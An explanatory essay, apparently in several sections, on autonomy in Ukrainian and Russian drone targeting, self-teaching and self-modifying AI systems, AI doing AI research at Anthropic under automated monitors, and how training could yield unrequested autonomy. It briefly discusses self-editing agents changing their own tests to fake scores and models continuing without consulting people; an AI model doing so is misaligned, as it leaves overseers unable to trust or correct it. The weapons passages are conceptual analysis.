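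The Pentagon's designation also changes the incentives for other suppliers, because it penalizes a firm for insisting on human control. This works against the risk of accidents, which discourages firms from removing that control. If a similar 2-point penalty applied in the two-player example to whichever side kept its operators, the loss from accidents would have to exceed 3 points, instead of 1, before a side did better by keeping them. Anthropic can keep its model out of fully autonomous weapons, but it can't stop a competitor from accepting the contract, and Amodei promised to help make the transition smooth if the department chose another provider.

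## How visual recognition lets a weapon select a target

A weapon can select a target without the kind of large general-purpose model that Anthropic can withhold. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, finds that Ukrainian firms train small models on small sets of images, often starting from open-source software. These models recognize certain kinds of objects in camera images. The weapon's autonomy depends on what people let it do after the model recognizes an object.

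### From a camera image to an attack

The process starts when a camera, heat sensor or radar records the scene. The pilot of an operator-guided drone watches the video on a screen or in goggles. In an autonomous weapon, the images may go only to the onboard computer, so a person may never see them.

Detection means finding parts of the image that could be targets. A pilot does this by eye and may miss a small object in poor footage, especially when tired. Software scans each frame of the live video, which has thirty or more frames a second.

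Classification means working out what the object probably is. A pilot might recognize an ambulance from its markings, or because someone told her over the radio to expect one, but software has only its sensor data and what its developers gave it beforehand. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes a method dating from the 1970s, in which software compares an object with a stored library of signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank. In 2017, developers used machine learning for this only in experiments. It is now in daily use, and it lets software learn from example images instead, but developers still choose the categories. The categories in ZIR, a Ukrainian kit, include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks.

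Tracking means following the object from frame to frame and predicting where it will go. A pilot tracks the object by steering, while in an autonomous weapon the software updates the object's position and steers towards it.

A pilot with a working link can keep reconsidering whether to attack until the last moment, and turn away if a child runs into the road. An autonomous weapon attacks if the object matches a category on its list and meets any other conditions people set before launch.

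Recognizing an object doesn't settle whether attacking it is lawful. Software can correctly classify a vehicle as a tank even as its crew climbs out to surrender. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing systems could not tell whether a target had surrendered or had civilians around it. The only exception they knew of was a retired Samsung sentry robot that could detect raised arms.

### Pointing out, holding and choosing

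The same recognition software can point out possible targets to an operator, track a target the operator has chosen, or select a target on its own.

The Bumblebee, a small drone that Ukraine uses in large numbers, comes from Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The drone's software identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from", a source close to the company told the defence publisher Janes (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*).

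The Bumblebee can also stay locked on a target. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, attacking a warehouse where his unit suspected that a Russian drone team was hiding. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. Lipa's navigator checked the camera image against a map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa flipped a switch, and the drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building. Lipa and his navigator had chosen the target, although nobody could have called the drone back after it lost its signal.

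On 6 July 2026, operators launched about six Russian drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The drones had no radio link to their operators. The software on one of them seems to have selected what to hit as it arrived, most likely propane tanks, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians.

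According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone had no antennas for remote control. Researchers read unencrypted data on a computer from the wreckage and found terrain images and code showing which categories of object the system would attack. This is good evidence that the drone flew without a pilot and could choose a target, but investigators had to infer what the software selected in the last few seconds. Most of the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, although Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its products.

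It can be hard to tell from outside how a weapon uses its recognition software. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 154 military systems with some automated targeting. Of these, 50 only helped an operator decide, and 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, mostly to defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Another 31 helped operators, but public sources didn't show whether they could also attack by themselves.

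### Whether "semi-autonomous" means anything

*Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, calls the distinction between the two kinds of weapon "a distinction without difference". The Pentagon's 2012 policy required an operator to select a semi-autonomous weapon's target or group of targets, but didn't define "operator". The operator could be the airman who pushes the button, the commander who orders her to, or the programmer who supplied the training data. If the programmer counts, a drone trained on pictures of Russian trucks attacks only a group that a human selected, so armed forces could call almost any weapon semi-autonomous.

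Commentators disagree about how autonomous the Zaporizhzhia attack was. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, puts the drone in the strongest category. *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (Salon, 2026), by a weapons scholar, calls the attack "a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting" because people had selected the petrol station.

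In a British test, eight drones found and picked their own targets, and a person only gave the go-ahead to strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). Although a person was in the loop, their approval may have added very little if they knew only what the drones showed them about the targets and had little time to look.

The objection that the label is easy to abuse is correct, but the cases on either side of the blurred boundary still differ in what a person knew about the particular object when she last had a choice. Lipa and his navigator had seen the building. The Russian operators knew which petrol station they were attacking, but not necessarily which object there the drone would aim at. A programmer who assembled training images months earlier knew neither the place nor the day. The International Committee of the Red Cross draws a similar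 line when it says that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target.

By this test, holding a target is clearly different from choosing one. Sending a drone to attack a certain kind of object in a given place falls somewhere between the two, depending on how many such objects are there. An operator who sends a drone to attack tanks in a field that contains one tank has nearly picked the target herself, but if she sends it to attack trucks in a city, the software makes almost the whole choice.

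### Ten lawful targets among a thousand vehicles

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that choice can matter. Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are lawful targets. The software detects 95% of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. On average, it flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 lawful targets and 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 other vehicles, so about two thirds of the vehicles it flags are not lawful targets.

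The software is still right about 98% of the vehicles, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure. But most of its selections are wrong because there are 99 other vehicles for every lawful target, so even a small error rate produces more false targets than there are real ones. The result depends heavily on the surroundings and on whether an operator checks the selections carefully. The last row of the table assumes that the operator rejects 90% of the wrong selections and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones.

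| Situation | Right selections | Wrong selections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lawful targets in 1,000, software alone | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| 100 lawful targets in 1,000, software alone | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 500 lawful targets in 1,000, software alone | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 10 lawful targets in 1,000, careful operator | 9.0 | 2.0 | 18% |

The same software could be fairly accurate on a military supply road and terrible in a town. Its developers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 2% to about 0.05%, or one vehicle in 2,000, to lower the share of wrong selections in the first row to 5%. An operator who approves everything leaves that share at 68%, so she helps only if she checks the selections.

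When the software only holds a target, the other 990 vehicles matter much less because the operator has already singled one out. The software just has to avoid losing it or switching to something else. A program that does this well enough may still be far from good enough to choose a target.

The calculation leaves out some things that would help the software. For instance, a drone might attack only the closest match instead of anything it flags. The calculation also leaves out the enemy's efforts to cause mistakes, and it treats "lawful target" as something a camera can recognize.

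It is also a reason to be careful with published error rates. CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects approaching drones and missiles. This could mean that 1.6% of its alarms are false, which would be excellent, or that 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alarm. In the second case, most of the alarms could be false, because there are far more cars and birds than missiles. The difference may not matter much for Zvook, since a false alarm might only cause a crew to switch on its radar unnecessarily, but it would matter a great deal for a weapon that attacked whatever it flagged.

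### What the evidence from Ukraine shows

The best documented use of visual recognition is keeping a drone locked on a target that its pilot has chosen. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that lets a pilot place a cursor on an object and hand over the final approach to the drone. The New York Times reports that the module's range grew from 400 metres to 2,000 by summer 2025, and that front-line units had received more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year. A Times reporter watched an unarmed drone repeatedly chase down a car, whatever the driver did, though this was in daylight, at low speed, with no other traffic or obstacles.

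Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. Without the starting number, a tenfold increase doesn't show how common these strikes are. Salon says there are no reliable counts, and that drones with these functions seem to be a small share of the millions both sides have used.

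It is much harder to establish how often software chooses the target. In early 2025 Russia reportedly introduced the V2U, a drone that can select and attack targets by itself after launch. According to Salon, versions recovered late that year no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator was in control. Yet in December 2025 The New York Times wrote that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission. Both reports could be true, because a person may still decide where to send the drone, which is one of those steps.

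AI targeting may be in far wider use on the Hornet, a longer-range drone from the company that makes the Bumblebee. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukraine used that many in about three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. Those figures come from one unnamed defence source.

Accounts conflict over whether the software or an operator chooses the Hornet's targets. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area and use AI to direct them "onto Russian military targets as they find them" (quoted in Teslova, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, 2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine deploys ex-Google CEO-backed AI Hornet drones against Russian logistics* relays a German newspaper's account in which the software highlights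 objects and an operator approves the target. When France 24 asked, the manufacturer declined to comment and the Ukrainian army didn't reply (*How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, republished by Modern Ghana, 2026). An operator may well approve targets when there is a link, while the software chooses them when there isn't. If even a tenth of the 10,000 chose their own targets, that would be a thousand such attacks, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they did.

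The claimed success rates are impressive but hard to compare. CSIS says that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. An unnamed Ukrainian official put the rate for manual control at 30–50% and predicted 80% with AI, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. DroneXL (2026) reports a rate of over 70% for Schmidt's drones. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian manufacturer, claims that its module raises hit rates two- to fivefold. A Russian Telegram channel puts the Hornet's rate at more than 80%. The channel has less reason to exaggerate the drone's performance, though it may want to frighten its own side into finding a defence.

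Raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% is a fivefold improvement, while raising it from 40% to 80% only doubles it, so the starting figure matters as much as the result. The definition of a hit also matters. The Ukrainian forces CSIS describes count landing within a "reasonable radius" as a hit. Checking these rates independently would require a record of every attempt, including the drones that disappeared.

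These rates also mainly measure whether a drone reached its target, not whether the target was the right one. Drones could hit 80% of the vehicles their software selected even if two thirds of the selected vehicles were civilian.

### Decoys, snow and unfamiliar scenes

A drone can fail even to stay on its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle that a person had chosen, then turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

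Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery as decoys. CSIS says recognition software can identify decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main obstacles for that software. The software probably detects some decoys and misses others, and which ones it detects probably changes as each side adapts. Developers therefore have to keep retraining their models with new images from the front.

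Standard cameras are less reliable in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and dense towns are harder for both software and skilled operators to interpret. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that false detections increase significantly in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. If snow raised the false-flag rate in the example from 2% to 4%, about four fifths of the selections would be wrong, up from two thirds.

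Software can also fail when the scene changes. In 2022, volunteers who later became a Ukrainian defence ministry team called Avengers trained models to spot Russian vehicles in footage from fixed cameras along major roads. The models became less useful after Russian forces retreated from the north and vehicles stopped moving freely along those roads. Drone footage showed vehicles from other angles and at other sizes, so the team had to build new datasets. They could do that because the system only informed analysts, but nobody can retrain a drone that is already flying without a link.

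Soldiers who use these systems are less enthusiastic than the people who sell them. A pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" that performed poorly with vehicles on uneven ground. Technicians told The New York Times that such weapons were brittle and less accurate than those controlled by skilled operators.

An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. He expects operators to guide drones to the target's area and leave only the final search to the software. That would help in the base-rate example if the area contained few vehicles that weren't lawful targets.

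### What the designs show about intention

Developers who build recognition so that a weapon can carry on without its operator are pursuing autonomy deliberately. Nazar Bigun, who co-founded NORDA Dynamics, was looking for a way to complete attacks after jamming had cut off the pilot. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, said the government was "trying to stimulate development of every stage of autonomy". But Bigun's module leaves the choice of target to the pilot, so the autonomy he intended was in finishing an attack, not in deciding what to attack.

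A fibre-optic drone trails a cable that can't be jammed, so its pilot stays in control. Armies' use of these drones therefore helps show whether they want autonomy itself or only resistance to jamming. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both sides struggled to make machine-learning drones work in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to producing more fibre-optic ones. This suggests that they mainly wanted drones that jamming couldn't stop, and would accept a human pilot if that worked. The evidence is imperfect, because the AI wasn't ready and a cable limits how far a drone can fly. Ukrainian commanders also want to take soldiers out of direct combat, since Russia has many more soldiers, but they told CSIS that people should keep making the decision to engage.

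The missing antennas are clearer evidence that the autonomy was deliberate. A drone with no equipment for contacting an operator can't wait for approval, and whoever built the Zaporizhzhia drones must have known that. When they fitted the drones with software that could select a target, they chose to do without an operator's final decision.

Developers can also build recognition to assist an operator, and someone else can then use it for autonomy. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that holds a target a person has chosen and one that chooses its own can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. If the software already identifies and ranks targets for an operator, removing the need for her approval may be a fairly small change.

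Perennial Autonomy seems close to this line. The source close to the company told Janes that the Bumblebee is "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous", because the company doesn't support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. But Janes's reference work describes the Hornet's system as "for the autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". The two descriptions are compatible if an operator has to approve each Hornet strike. In that case, the company's restraint depends on a rule that someone could later relax. A unit that keeps losing its link over a Russian supply road would have a reason to ask for that change.

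The original developers of recognition software may not have intended it for weapons. Skydio, an American drone maker, developed object tracking to follow athletes and later adapted it for military reconnaissance. Whoever removes the need for an operator's approval does so on purpose, but may work for a different company or army from the one that developed the recognition software. Outsiders may also be unable to tell that the approval step has been removed. Investigators could tell what the Zaporizhzhia drone was looking for only because its software was unencrypted. Ukrainian developers encrypt theirs, according to CSIS, so the wreckage of one of their drones might reveal little more than a camera and a computer.

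## What self-teaching systems learn and what their designers keep fixed

The recognition software in these drones learns from images that people collected and sorted into categories they chose. Some other systems generate their own training material. In self-play, a system practises against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength and can keep improving for weeks without help. While it trains, it is highly autonomous, and nobody tells it what to practise next. Whether this is a step towards self-set goals depends on which parts of the process the system can change.

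### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 started by imitating human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017 (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), started with random moves and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explains how it trained.

The program's neural network takes in a board position and the moves that led to it, and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each move the player could make, including a pass. The second, v, is a single number that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

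Before each move, the program looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation follows moves that have worked well so far, or that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the value into its estimate for every move along the way. Moves that keep looking good get more of the simulations, and early in a game, each move's share becomes its probability in a new list, π. If p gives a move 10% and 800 of the 1,600 simulations try it, π gives it 50%. After the first 30 moves, the program plays the move with the most simulations.

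Because π comes from looking ahead, it usually picks much stronger moves than p. The program uses it to play a whole game against itself, and the rules then determine the winner. For each position in the game, z is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if she lost. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

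- (z − v)² is the error in predicting the result. If the network gave v = 0.6 and the player won, the error is 0.4² = 0.16. If she lost, it is 1.6² = 2.56.
- −πᵀ log p measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. It multiplies the logarithm of each probability in p by the matching probability in π, adds up the products (the ᵀ is notation for this sum) and reverses the sign. Suppose the search splits its visits 75% to 25% between two moves. The term is about 0.69 if the network gave each move 50%, and falls to its minimum of about 0.56 if the network also gave them 75% and 25%.
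- c‖θ‖² discourages large parameters. θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant, here 0.0001. This helps to stop the network from memorizing accidents of particular games.

The network learns to predict which moves the search will select, and a better network makes the next search stronger. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself without human intervention. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0.

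Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. This network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player defeated it after less than a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use and eventually chose some previously unknown sequences over them. It was late to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn almost at once.

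### What AlphaGo Zero did not learn

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built into AlphaGo Zero. The program had the complete rules of Go, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. They chose scoring rules that give a definite result even if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, and they ended every game after 722 moves. They shaped the network to fit a 19 × 19 grid and used the fact that the rules still hold when the board is rotated or reflected. They also let a new version of the network generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far.

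AlphaGo Zero had no influence over what counted as winning. The scoring rules determined each game's result, z, and training taught the network to predict z and to favor the moves that the search found best for winning. The program also didn't decide when to play. DeepMind started the training and stopped it after three days, or after 40 days for a larger version. The program could resign games it was losing and adjusted its own threshold for doing so, but only to meet its designers' target that fewer than 5% of the games it resigned should be ones it could have won.

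Russell and Norvig's textbook defines autonomy in terms of learning. By that definition, AlphaGo Zero was much more autonomous than its predecessors because it relied far less on human knowledge of Go. But it had no more control over its final goal than they did.

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, no longer needed the rules for its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how it learns a model of the game from experience and plans with that model. MuZero turns what it observes, such as a Go board or the screen of an Atari video game, into an internal summary. For each move it considers, it predicts the next summary, then uses that to predict which moves look promising and how well the game will go. Training corrects these predictions against what happened in real play. MuZero outperformed earlier systems on the Atari games and still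 played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* says that its agent, MuZero, can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". MuZero can discover the rules, or something close enough to plan with, but it can't choose them. If its model of chess let rooks move diagonally, its plans would go wrong and training would correct the model. The score also still came from the real game.

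### A language model that sets its own exercises

Most of the work people want from language models has no winner and no complete set of rules. Developers who train these models by reinforcement learning usually supply thousands of problems with known answers and reward the model for getting them right. Good problems take experts a lot of time to write, and problems that can still teach a model something get harder to write as models improve.

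In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model writes problems and solves them. Each problem involves a short computer program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

To make a new problem, the model looks at some of its earlier ones and writes a program and an input that differ from them. Standard Python software runs the program twice. It rejects the problem if the program crashes, gives different outputs or uses forbidden packages. Otherwise, the output becomes the correct answer. The model then tries to solve the problem, Python checks its answer, and training rewards the model for both making and solving problems.

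For solving a problem, the model earns 1 point. For writing one, it earns

1 − r,

where r is the share of its attempts at the problem that succeed. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, it earns nothing for writing the problem. So a problem that the model solves twice in eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it solves six times earns 0.25. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for problems that the model can only just solve.

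The process started with one trivial program, which returns whatever it receives. A fairly small model that already specialized in code then improved its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though all the exercises were about code.

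The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code, and the results depended heavily on the starting model. A version of Meta's Llama gained only 3.2 points, while the same model gained 4.5 from a rival method that used human-selected problems.

The model chose its exercises, but its designers decided what made an exercise worth setting, which three kinds of problem it could set, and what software checked the answers. The method depends on this check, but Python can establish only whether an answer is right, not whether the reasoning behind it is acceptable. The Llama version occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning. The method would also be much harder to use for tasks like negotiation, where no program can reliably mark the answers.

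### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more radical design, the "Gödel machine", which would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice. Adding a tool to a coding agent, for example, might help, or it might lead the underlying model to make mistakes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with a test.

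The system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its instructions and tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Agents with poor scores stay in the archive because a change that lowers an agent's score may still lead to a better agent later.

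After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were mostly sensible engineering. For example, the agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

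Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It improved at first and then levelled off, which suggests that the agents in the main experiment had become better at improving agents. The system selected agents using the same benchmark that measured their progress, so the best score may be slightly inflated. But at least some of the improvement was general, because the best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, without having practised on that benchmark.

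The loop never changed the language model itself. Retraining it would have cost too much, so the SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. The finished agent scored 59.5% when the researchers switched it to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also could not alter the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for choosing which agent to modify next. They ran in isolated environments with strict time limits.

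The designers' rule for entering the archive selects for agents that can edit code. An agent that deleted its own ability to do so would leave no descendants, so every agent in the archive can modify itself. Someone who saw only the archive might wrongly conclude that the agents wanted to keep this ability.

Later systems leave less of the self-improvement process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that one successor, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and reports gains in several fields. The Huxley-Gödel Machine credits agents for how productive their whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem.

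No matter how much of itself a system can edit, it needs a test it can't edit. Otherwise it could get a perfect score by changing the test, and its scores would be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of a future system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary. But they also suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, so that improvement would no longer be tied to a single objective. People would then have less control over what the agents got better at.

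### AI that works on AI

Training a new language model was too expensive for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but AI companies regularly train new models, and their existing models do a growing share of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs.

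The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

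Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The rise is probably too large to be just an artefact of the ratings, but the 26% figure is much less certain than it looks. A model might overrate other models' contributions, or written records might miss the conversation in which a researcher had the important idea.

Supervision at AL4 also seems to rely heavily on software. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that a monitor checked every action before it took effect. Out of more than a billion decisions in August, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and roughly 50 of those reach people. People see far more than those 50, because staff also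 supervise the agents they have set to work. Still, with so many agents running, people must be leaving most individual actions unread.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes, though Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because its work creates new delays. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at the company, as Amdahl's law would predict.

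When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos, an earlier model, it also estimated that AI's boost to staff productivity would have to be roughly ten times larger to produce a sustained doubling of the overall pace of progress.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputes this. Ten times the reported fourfold gain in productivity would be about fortyfold. The essay's author thinks that making researchers work 40 times faster would speed up progress far more than twofold, and guesses that a factor of five would be enough to double it. If that is right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace. The title suggests that the author doubts the gain was that large. Part of the disagreement may be about what "productivity" means, since an engineer can produce four times as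 much code without getting research results four times as quickly.

Other evidence also shows the gap Naam described between test scores and real work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which systems rerun the code behind published papers to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. But in November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the recent Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

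### Whether the improvement can sustain itself

If AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help even more, progress could keep speeding up. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the phrase for anything from a slight feedback effect to research done without humans. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether progress would continue to accelerate if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

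Their model tracks two quantities. A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, so if A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train an equally good model. C is the capability of the models. The model connects them through elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. In simplified notation, progress accelerates by itself if

e₁ + e₂ · e₃ > 1.

Here e₁ is the direct effect of a 1% rise in A on how much A improves in the next period. It captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The other two terms describe the indirect effect through AI, where e₃ is how much a 1% rise in A adds to C, and e₂ is how much a 1% rise in C adds to the next improvement in A. The threshold is 1 because when A is 1% larger, the next improvement must also be 1% larger to keep the percentage growth rate the same.

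Suppose, with invented numbers, that e₁ is 0.4, e₂ is 0.8 and e₃ is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so each round of progress brings a smaller percentage gain than the last, and growth slows unless people add researchers or computers. If AI becomes more useful in research and e₂ rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself.

To compare this condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that to meet it, each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise makes research about 2.4 times as productive, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would need it to become about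 four times as productive.

The loop therefore seems too weak to sustain itself for now, but the paper finds that it has been getting stronger and doesn't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration behind this estimate "very loose" and a first draft.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. For example, if low-level software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. AI might also become very good at optimizing algorithms without improving as much at other work, or the research might stall for lack of data or computing power for experiments.

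However, this calibration leaves out an economic feedback loop in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes that loop. In its simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of research in other fields. By Anthropic's own index, software research has not been fully automated at the company.

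Automation and acceleration can also occur separately. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could take over all AI research, as OpenAI's planned automated researcher might one day do, and progress could still slow down if new ideas became hard enough to find. Conversely, AI could speed up research a lot while people still chose every project. So even a self-sustaining loop wouldn't show that AI systems were choosing what to improve. In all the systems below, people have so far made that choice.

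| System | What it learns or changes | What stays fixed | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | How to evaluate positions and choose moves | The rules, the meaning of winning, the training method, and when to play | DeepMind's researchers, using the existing rules of Go |
| MuZero | The same, plus its own model of how the game works | The real game, its score and the training method | DeepMind's researchers and the makers of the games |
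| Absolute Zero | Which exercises to set and how to solve them | The kinds of exercise, the reward formulas and the Python check | Zhao and colleagues |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, its instructions and the way it works through a problem | The language model, the benchmarks and the rules for keeping and selecting agents | Zhang and colleagues, the benchmarks' authors and the companies that trained the models |
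| Claude, in the AI research it leads at Anthropic | Code and experiments that help to produce later models | The high-level request and the arrangements for supervision | Anthropic's staff |

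## How training can produce autonomy that nobody specified

In all of those systems, people chose what would earn a reward but had much less control over how each system earned it. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer some previously unknown corner sequences, which did no harm because it could only play legal Go moves. A model that learns to finish office work can also pick up unexpected habits, and one of them may be to continue without consulting anybody.

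### Planning that nobody asked for

Carlsmith's argument from available techniques depends on training examples being scarce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to automate 1,000 office tasks. Training a separate system for each might take 10,000 examples per task, or ten million in total. A general planner that can learn each task from 100 examples would need only 100,000, on top of its general training. If that general training costs less than the 9.9 million examples it saves, the planner is cheaper, even if none of the tasks requires planning. Carlsmith sees a possible hint of this pattern in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that learned from general text before any adaptation to particular jobs.

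A planner can still wait for approval before acting, so efficiency is a better explanation for its planning than for its autonomy. But a planner that trains in a simulation where no one approves its moves never learns to wait, so the developer has to add that behaviour later.

Carlsmith points out that training a system on huge amounts of internet text seems a poor way to limit what it understands about its own situation. Even if a developer only wants a model to write good emails, the training text also includes descriptions of how companies monitor software and switch it off.

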